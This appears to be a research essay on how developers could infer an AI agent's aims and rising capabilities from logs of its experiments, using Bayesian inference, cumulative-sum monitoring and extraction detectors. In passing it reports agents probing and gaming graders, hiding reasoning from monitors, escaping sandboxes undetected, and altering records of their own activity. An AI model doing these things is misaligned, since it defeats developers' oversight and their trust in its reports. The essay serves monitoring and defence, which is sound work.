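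An agent doing the task would submit a blank 11 per cent of the time, while one studying the grader would do so 89 per cent of the time. A blank is 8.2 times as likely from an agent studying the grader, so seeing one raises the probability that the agent is doing so from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. Three independent blanks multiply the odds by 8.2 three times, or by about 545, and raise that probability to about 85 per cent.

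This result holds only if the agent chose each blank separately. If a loop in the agent's code sent the same blank three times, the developer has seen only one choice, and the suspicion should stay near 8 per cent. The result also depends heavily on β. If β is 1, even three independent blanks raise the suspicion only to about 8 per cent.

### Adding an innocent explanation

The 85 per cent figure rests on the assumption that the agent is either doing the task or studying the grader. But the agent could also be debugging, since programmers often submit a blank file to check that a system receives it and returns a sensible error. Suppose the developer gives debugging a prior of 10 per cent, and a blank submission is as useful to a debugging agent as to one studying the grader.

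| Explanation | Before (%) | After one blank (%) | After three blanks (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing the task | 89.0 | 49.8 | 1.5 |
| Debugging | 10.0 | 45.7 | 89.6 |
| Studying the grader | 1.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

The same three blanks now leave only a 9 per cent chance that the agent is studying the grader. More blanks would hardly raise that figure, because they are equally likely whether the agent is debugging or studying the grader. Debugging therefore stays ten times as likely, and the chance that the agent is studying the grader can never exceed 1 in 11.

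To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs to see a choice that the two kinds of agent would make differently. An agent that is debugging should lose interest once it knows that the grader reads its files. An agent that is studying the grader might go on to submit a wrong answer in confident language. Suppose this submission is worth 0.8 to the agent studying the grader and 0.1 to the others, while varying the data is worth 0.1 to that agent and 0.8 to the others. One such submission raises the suspicion that the agent is studying the grader from 9 to 45 per cent, and a second raises it to 87 per cent.

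The developer doesn't have to wait for this to happen. Showing the agent evidence that the submission system works would remove its reason for debugging. If the blanks continued, the innocent explanation would become much less likely. The developer can rank possible experiments like this one by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the agent's goal.

### Working backwards from paid information

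Economists face a similar problem when people seem to make mistakes. A shopper who misses a cheaper brand may be irrational, or may have decided that comparing prices wasn't worth the time. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, derived a test for whether a person's pattern of mistakes could be rational given some cost of information.

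Part of the test is whether the person would have done better by moving attention from one decision to another. Suppose an inspector sorts good parts from faulty ones on two production lines, and half the parts on each line are faulty. A correct decision is worth $1 on the first line and $10 on the second. The inspector is right 90 per cent of the time on the first line and 70 per cent on the second, so one decision on each line is worth $7.90 in total, on average. If a given level of accuracy takes the same effort on both lines, swapping the two levels would raise this to $9.70 with no extra effort. No assumption about how much effort accuracy takes can then explain the inspector's choice. Either the inspector is making a mistake or the stakes aren't what the observer thought, perhaps because the manager only checks the first line.

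If the accuracies were reversed, the inspector would pass the test, and the observer could also estimate the cost of the extra accuracy. The inspector would be more accurate on the second line, where the extra accuracy is worth $2, but not on the first, where it is worth 20 cents, so its cost must be between 20 cents and $2.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI agent that investigates a minor part of its task far more thoroughly than a major one. But the observer has to watch many similar decisions and know both the right answer to each and the supposed stakes. The test also shows only that the supposed stakes don't fit the agent's behavior, without identifying the real ones.

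Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, try to infer the stakes themselves. In their main examples, a doctor chooses tests one at a time and decides when to stop and name a diagnosis, knowing that the patient could develop complications first. The doctor wants to avoid a wrong diagnosis, finish in time and keep down the cost of tests. Their method uses Bayes' rule and an exponential choice formula like the one above to infer which weights on these three aims best explain the doctor's recorded choices. It can also compare kinds of decision-maker, such as one who plans ahead and one who looks only one test ahead.

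In one simulation, a doctor treated one type of error as three times as serious as another. From 300 cases, the method gave the highest probability to weights that matched the true ones. In a second simulation, a hospital secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease. The method detected the bias by comparing 300 of the hospital's cases with 1,000 from the rest of its network.

These conditions were favourable because the observer knew every possible diagnosis, every available test and how often each test gave each result. An observer of open-ended research would have no such list. Jarrett and van der Schaar also warn that more than one set of preferences almost always fits the behaviour, so their method gives a probability for each set instead of a single answer. For instance, doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. An observer can therefore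 infer from the choices that a doctor cares three times as much about one error as another, but not how much the doctor cares about either.

### What people can tell by watching

People make this kind of inference without any equations. For *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*, Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) filmed volunteers shaking a closed box, in one round to work out how many objects it held and in the other to work out the objects' shape. Other people then watched two silent videos of the same volunteer, one from each round, and judged which was which. Random guessing would be right half the time.

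In the first experiment, 100 observers were right 76.2 per cent of the time. But the box had held coins in one round and a single large solid in the other, so the observers might have been responding to how the contents moved. In a later experiment, the box held the same 20 small cubes in both rounds, and the volunteers were told only what to guess. Observers were still right 63.7 per cent of the time, and did just as well when they knew almost nothing about the game. Volunteers often shook the box up and down to judge number and tilted it from side to side to judge shape.

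Observers could recognise volunteers' aims even when the volunteers failed. In a harder version of the game, only 4 of 18 volunteers got both answers right. Observers identified the aim correctly 65.9 per cent of the time overall, and they also did better than chance with volunteers who had got both answers wrong.

In *Inferring epistemic intention in simulated physical microworlds*, Droop and Bramley (2022) showed 110 adults screen recordings of players moving objects around a simulated two-dimensional world. Each player was trying to learn either the relative masses of two objects or the magnet-like force between them. Observers recognised the goals of successful players more often than those of unsuccessful ones. Seeing the players' fine movements also helped observers recognise when a player was trying to learn about mass. If this carries over to AI, it should be easier to infer the aims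 of an agent that experiments well, and a detailed log of its actions should be more useful than a list of finished experiments.

Observers can also tell whether a person is trying to learn anything at all. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) compared people who shook a box to learn about its contents with people who shook it to do something, such as shuffle the objects or make them jump. One hundred observers watched 216 videos of the shaking and could tell the two groups apart, even when nobody had told them which actions to expect.

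This is good evidence that a person's experiments reveal something about their aims, but the signal is weak. An observer who is right 76.2 per cent of the time is right 3.2 times as often as wrong, so their judgement would raise a 1 per cent suspicion to only about 3 per cent. The judgement of an observer who is right 63.7 per cent of the time would raise it to less than 2 per cent. The observers also had an easier task than a developer does, because they knew that each pair contained one video of each kind and they were watching other people, whose bodies and habits they share.

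### Recognising attempts to copy a model

AI companies already infer customers' aims from their questions when looking for attempts to copy a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data, even though a single such request looks harmless.

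Anthropic doesn't report how often its detection methods miss such a campaign or flag an innocent customer. Besides the questions, it had internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms, which it used to attribute the campaigns to particular companies.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested whether the questions alone can reveal an attempt to copy a model. They turned each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether a batch of 1,500 questions differed from ordinary batches by more than ordinary batches differ from one another. The test gave a false alarm on 0.3 per cent of ordinary batches and caught every batch made up entirely of a copier's questions. It caught 94 per cent of batches in which one question in ten came from a copier, and 59 per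 cent when it was one in twenty. PRADA, an older method that they adapted for comparison, gave false alarms on 7.3 per cent of ordinary batches and caught 77.8 per cent of the pure copying batches.

This kind of test is harder to apply to real traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried it on weekly records of real conversations with a chatbot. A threshold meant to give false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks gave them in 11.6 per cent. Ordinary users' interests change over time, and groups of users often ask similar things. A homework deadline, for example, can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems.

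Khilar built detectors that allow for this by comparing each week's most closely coordinated group of accounts with those from past weeks. On 17 weeks of data not used to design them, the detectors caught simple copying campaigns 86 to 100 per cent of the time, with false alarms in about 2 per cent of cases. But the 50 copying accounts made up 14 to 50 per cent of the accounts in each test, a far larger share than a real provider would see. When the share was 2.5 per cent or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

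Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, studied six methods of copying a model. Some pick questions from an existing collection, while others build their own from templates. They also tested ten defences, three of which look only at the questions, and found that defences varied in effectiveness across copying methods.

A detector that reliably spots unusual questions may not show why somebody asked them. Khilar simulated a harmless team that used a few accounts to run a standard mathematics exam on the model. Whether it used three accounts or ten, the team set off one detector in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as a copying campaign did. Someone measuring a model's mathematical ability and someone trying to copy it may ask the same questions, just as a debugging agent and an agent studying the grader may both submit blanks.

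### Experiments that a dangerous project would need

An observer can also start from a feared goal and work out which experiments it would require. Anyone developing a new weapon or material, however well they reason, has to test it in a laboratory or a good enough simulation. Experts in the field can often predict those tests, and so which machines, materials and specialists the project would need. Security agencies could watch for these, or for known side effects of the experiments. Some resources, such as large computing clusters, have so many legitimate uses that inspectors would also need to check what their owners were running.

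The absence of an experiment that a project would probably need is also evidence against the project. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a laboratory has a secret weapons project. There is a 95 per cent chance that such a project would need a certain test, and an 80 per cent chance that the agency would notice the test. No innocent laboratory would run it. If the agency sees no test, the probability of a project falls to about 2.6 per cent. This reasoning fails if the project can replace the test with a simulation that the agency can't see, which may become easier as AI improves.

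Screening DNA orders puts this approach into practice. Many companies that make DNA to order compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before agreeing to produce it. Building a dangerous virus from scratch requires its genetic material, so screeners can foresee an order for part of that material. An AI agent running biological experiments through outside laboratories would often have to order DNA, and people could check its work at that point even if they couldn't follow its reasoning.

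But a match to a dangerous sequence is weak evidence of a harmful aim, because vaccine researchers may need part of the same virus. If a vaccine project and a weapons project are equally likely to order a sequence, the order doesn't help tell them apart. Companies therefore also check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, which changes the prior in Bayes' rule. Screeners can measure how often their software recognises a dangerous sequence, but it is much harder to measure how often they judge a customer's intentions correctly, because they rarely learn what a refused customer would have done.

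### When different aims lead to the same experiment

Khilar gives a limit on how often any monitor can catch a harmful group that behaves identically to an innocent one. If the innocent group appears in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may give false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the harmful group at most α/π of the time. Suppose a harmless team runs the same questions as a copier in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of weeks. A monitor that caught the copier more than 10 per cent of the time would also flag the harmless team too often. A better algorithm can't raise this limit without other information that distinguishes the two groups.

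If the groups differ even slightly, the observer can eventually tell them apart by waiting. Khilar uses a standard result that the average number of independent observations needed is about

ln(1/α)/D

where α is again the rate of false alarms and D measures how much the two goals differ in the choices they predict. With the original values for blank submissions, 0.8 and 0.1, D is about 1.64, so a developer who accepts a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm needs about three choices. If the values were 0.5 and 0.4, D would be about 0.045 and the developer would need about 100. That may be practical for an agent that runs thousands of small experiments, but not for one that runs a few enormous ones.

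The waiting time assumes that the observer knows what each experiment is worth under each goal. That worth also depends on what the agent believes, so an unusual experiment can come from an ordinary goal and an unusual belief. An agent that checks whether anyone reads its log may want to hide something, or it may be deciding how much detail to write. Lack of skill can also be mistaken for a difference in goals. The agents in Athanor rarely checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. They may have cared only about the final score, or they may not have seen how useful the check would be.

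An agent can also seek information for its own sake. One trained with an intrinsic reward might submit a blank because it had never done so before, even though no decision depended on the result. Including curiosity as a possible explanation would lower the suspicion further, as including debugging did.

An agent's response to a result can help show why it ran the experiment. Suppose an agent submits a blank answer and unexpectedly gets full marks. If it was curious, it might try a few variations and move on, while if it was debugging, it would probably report the fault. If it then submitted a blank as its final answer, that would be much stronger evidence about its aims than the first blank was.

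## Turning experiment records into an early warning

A single odd experiment can have several explanations, but a company that logs everything its agents run can compare thousands of choices. It could use the log for early warning of a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, or of an agent doing serious harm in pursuit of something its developers never asked for. These need separate checks, because an agent can become much better at research without having unwanted aims, and even a weak agent can show signs of them, such as repeatedly probing its own grader.

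### Signs of rising capability

If AI systems were taking over research, they would learn more from each experiment and propose a larger share of the experiments, and people would correct them less often.

To measure how much an agent learns, a developer could have it forecast each result before the run. The agent learns little from a result it was already nearly sure of. A surprising result may be only noise, so the developer would also have to check that the agent's later forecasts improve.

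Progress per dollar is easier to calculate but can mislead. Zhou and colleagues report that in Athanor, the project in which four agents trained a small model, the best score reached about 50 after $1,100 of spending, while the last six points cost about $8,000. Progress per dollar fell about fortyfold even though the agents did not change. A developer would have to repeat the project with each new model to find out whether newer agents choose better experiments.

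Corrections can become rarer because agents make fewer mistakes or because reviewers can't keep up. A company could tell the difference by having people carefully review 200 randomly chosen experiments a week. If routine corrections fell from 10 per cent of experiments to 2 per cent, but the careful reviewers still wanted to change 10 per cent of their sample, the agents wouldn't have improved.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests similar indicators. The report came out of a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. One indicator is how a company divides computing power between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI, which could show how far managers trust AI's research taste. Another is how often people review the AI's work or step in. The report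 marks indicators that look especially valuable or especially easy to collect. Human review is in a group marked as valuable but not marked as easy to collect, and the division of computing power has neither mark.

Toner and colleagues also warn that new data may not settle the argument about an intelligence explosion. If AI proposed more of the experiments, people who expect rapid progress would see this as the start of it. Sceptics could reply that AI had taken over only the experiments that are easiest to specify and score. A useful record therefore has to include each experiment's type.

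### Signs of unwanted aims

An agent's experiments are worrying when they have nothing to do with its task, or when they target its own evaluation, permissions or training. To recognise them, a reviewer has to know the task and what the agent was allowed to access or change. For example, testing for an internet connection is reasonable if the agent has to download datasets, but strange if it has to prove a theorem.

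Athanor's record covers 500 jobs and 255 requested evaluations. It has four parts: a journal of accepted requests and state changes, a family tree of the trained models, full transcripts of the agents' sessions, and past versions of the agents' files and notes.

| What the record should hold | Warning that needs it | Where it is in Athanor's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposed the experiment and who changed it | Capability | Journal (always an agent) |
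| A forecast made before the result | Capability | Notes or transcript, if the agent made one |
| Result and cost | Capability | Journal and evaluation results |
| Models and data the experiment built on | Both | Family tree |
| Proposals the agent dropped | Both | Notes or transcript, if the agent wrote them down |
| Task and permissions at the time | Aims | One goal and one set of rules for the whole project |
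| Files and services the agent touched | Aims | Transcript |
| Requests the system refused | Aims | Transcript |

The last row matters because the requests a system refuses may be the most revealing ones, and Athanor's journal lists only the accepted ones.

Even in this small project, innocent behaviour could look suspicious. The 255 evaluations covered only 174 models, so 81, nearly a third, were repeats. A reviewer looking for agents that probe their evaluator might flag those repeats. But the agents had noticed that the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one, so they retested 23 of their leading models. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. Of the agents' 2,611 commands, 41 also failed, mostly because of a wrong name or argument. A crude detector could mistake those failures for attempts to do something forbidden.

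### A thousand false alarms a day

One person could read through Athanor's 500 jobs. Suppose instead that a company's agents run 100,000 experiments a day, and one of those is worrying. A detector catches 99 per cent of worrying experiments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. Each day it flags about 1,000 innocent experiments and, almost always, the worrying one, so a flagged experiment has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being worrying. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

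Catching every worrying experiment instead of 99 per cent would hardly change this. For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent experiment in 100,000. Counting only the experiments that a second detector with the same error rates also flags would cut false alarms to about ten a day, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since an agent whose job is to repair a grader would set off both.

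### Adding up the evidence for each agent

An agent with an unwanted aim will probably act on it more than once. Suppose the 100,000 experiments come from 1,000 agents running 100 each, and the same agent runs the one worrying experiment each day. The detector flags that agent about twice a day and the others about once each. The company can learn very little from a single day, because an ordinary agent gets two or more flags on about a quarter of days, but the difference adds up over several weeks.

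The *cumulative sum* test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, keeps a running score for each agent:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(P₁(xₙ)/P₀(xₙ)))

Here xₙ records whether the detector flagged the agent's n-th experiment. P₁ is the probability of that outcome for an agent with an unwanted aim, and P₀ is the probability for an ordinary agent. Because the score can't fall below zero, an agent can't use a long period of good behaviour to offset later flags. The company investigates when the score reaches a threshold h.

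An ordinary agent runs at least e^h experiments, on average, before causing a false alarm. When h is 11.5, that is about 100,000 experiments, so the whole company gets at most about one false alarm a day instead of 1,000.

The drawback is that the warning takes time. If five of an agent's 100 daily experiments are worrying, the detector flags 5.9 per cent of all the agent's experiments instead of 1 per cent. Each flag adds 1.77 to the score and each unflagged experiment subtracts 0.05. On average the score rises by 0.057 per experiment, so it reaches 11.5 after about 200 experiments, or two days. The table gives approximate delays for other cases.

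| Worrying experiments per day, out of the agent's 100 | Delay with one false alarm a day | Delay with one false alarm every 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 days | 42 days |
| 5 | 2 days | 3 days |
| 20 | 6 hours | 9 hours |

Cutting false alarms a hundredfold makes the company wait only about 40 per cent longer. But these figures assume that the company set up the test for the right rate of worrying experiments. If it expected five a day and the agent ran one, the score would tend to drift back to zero. The company could run several versions of the test side by side, each set for a different rate, with slightly higher thresholds to keep false alarms down.

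The calculation also assumes that an ordinary agent's flags are independent of one another. An agent repairing a grader might get flags all week, so the company should compare it with agents doing similar work. Adding up evidence doesn't help against a single disastrous experiment, which the company has to block in advance. Blocking is practical only for actions that harmless experiments rarely need, such as an agent changing its own permissions.

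Copies of one model may share its aims, so the company should also keep a score for each model. If all 1,000 agents ran one worrying experiment a day, the daily number of flags would nearly double, from about 1,000 to 1,980. A single agent doing so would add only about one flag a day, too few to notice when the total normally varies by about 30 from day to day.

### When agents write down less of their reasoning

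An agent's written reasoning can help a reviewer tell a debugging test from an attempt to fool the grader, but such text is becoming a less complete guide to how models think. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, examines how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected.

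凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives some of the measurements. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take the same student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

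Better pretraining seems to be one cause. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and others at OpenAI, found that models that predict text better after pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of this link and asks all the leading companies to publish their own figures. If the link holds, written reasoning will become less informative during a rapid rise in capability, when a company most needs it. But the OpenAI team calls its measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can reason without writing may still write down the reasoning that matters.

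Actions are still visible, but monitoring them alone has become less reliable too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, which restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 per cent of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This is mildly encouraging for experiment records, since an experiment usually takes computing time and returns a result, so it is harder to miss than a single command.

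A system that knows people are watching may choose different experiments. OpenAI has also reported agents that tried to alter records of their own activity, so a company should keep its experiment log where agents can't change it.

### Experiments that leave no record

A model can test an idea and reject it in its reasoning, and someone watching only its actions would not see the test. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3 when it planned several moves ahead instead of trying them.

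The capability warning could still work after this change, because an agent that thinks instead of testing needs fewer recorded experiments to get the same result. A log can even show that information is missing. Suppose each of five unrelated projects has 20 plausible settings, only one of which works. An agent that guessed would have about a one in three million chance of picking the right setting first time in all five. If an agent did this, it must have learned the answers from training, reading, silent reasoning or experiments missing from the log, and the company could investigate which.

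The warning about aims would be affected more, because an agent could form a harmful plan without leaving any trace. But an agent can't deduce facts that don't follow from what it already knows. If it doesn't know how its grader treats blank answers, it has to submit one, read the grader's code or find a description of it, and the company can log any of these actions. This protection will weaken as models learn more about how developers build graders.

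### How much notice a company would get

Toner and colleagues classify signs from inside AI companies as trailing indicators. They think benchmarks may give earlier warning, because a model can do a task before anybody uses it for that task. This is a good objection to relying on the share of experiments that AI proposes, but an experiment still comes before the model it improves. Suppose a model released in January starts choosing much better experiments, and the findings go into a model that testers receive in June. The experiment records would come after the January model's benchmark scores but up to five months before the June model's.

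The same happens on a small scale in Athanor. The median reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took another 26 minutes, so someone reading the log would typically see a new idea for such training about two hours before its score.

Benchmarks are also scarce for the skills that matter most here. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into four levels of increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the two hardest levels, and they warned that evidence of progress on these might not appear until shortly before AI could do all of the work. A log of who proposed each experiment and how it turned out would give direct evidence of AI's ability to come up with ideas.

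METR has since begun testing such skills, but people still have to judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Tasks with checkable answers have to get longer as models improve, and timing three skilled people on a 30-hour task takes 90 hours of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. In Axios's *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release.

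Time horizons are more reliable for measuring the trend than the current level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error that large would move the date of reaching any given horizon by more than four months, which could be all the warning a company hoped to get. Equal ratios between horizons also don't mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

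Test tasks may also be easier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of models' time horizons, meaning the length of tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress. Experiment records avoid this problem because they describe the real work.

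### Who could see the records

Each of Athanor's agents could read the whole team's records, and the project's operator could see everything. Outsiders rarely get comparable access to a leading AI company. The closest precedent is METR's study of Anthropic, in which the company could redact anything that wasn't public. METR kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Experiment records would be especially hard to share because they would show rivals what worked and what failed.

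Toner and colleagues call current disclosure "patchy". Companies have little incentive to collect this information, much of it is sensitive, and they may release only what helps them attract investors. Companies could give the government detailed indicators and the public a more general report. But some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally and that a legal requirement could make them more guarded. Better protection for whistleblowers might bring out information in the most serious cases.

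The public report could consist of counts, such as how many experiments AI proposed, how many of those proposals people changed, and how many alarms the company investigated. An inspector could check the counts without taking a copy of the log. If the company had classified all of 300 randomly chosen entries correctly, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of entries were wrong. Sampling wouldn't reveal experiments that the company never logged, but comparing the log with the company's total use of computing power might reveal the larger ones.

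### A test on past logs

AI companies probably already have much of the data needed to test whether these signals come early. A researcher would first decide how to measure each signal and what level counts as an alarm, then go through a company's logs from 2024 to 2026 week by week, using only what was available at the time. Someone else would work out from the company's models when progress sped up, as METR did when it dated the change at Anthropic to October 2025.

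The test would measure the number of weeks between the alarm and the acceleration. Benchmark scores and time horizons should go through the same test, with thresholds set to give the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise a signal that was nearly always on would seem to give the earliest warning.

Success at one company would be little evidence that the signal works. A useless signal that raised one alarm at a random time in two years would have a 12.5 per cent chance of raising it in the three months before the acceleration. The chance of this happening at three companies would be 0.2 per cent, if the alarms were independent.

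Small projects would provide more cases. Thirty repeats of Athanor would cost about $360,000. Researchers could cut off each log halfway and check whether the agents' choices predicted the final score better than the halfway score did. If they didn't, the company could monitor only the scores.

The warning about aims needs a different test. Researchers could mix logs from before known incidents with ordinary logs from similar tasks, then see whether reviewers who didn't know the outcomes could pick out the pre-incident logs. Serious incidents are rare, so the first results would be uncertain.

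Toner and colleagues recommend collecting indicators but don't test them on past logs. Zhou and colleagues use Athanor's log to explain how the agents reached their result, not whether anyone could have predicted it. It is unclear whether any company has tested indicators on its own past records. Without such a test, a company could reasonably use its records to decide which experiments to investigate, but it would have little basis for treating a log without warning signs as evidence that no jump in capability was coming.
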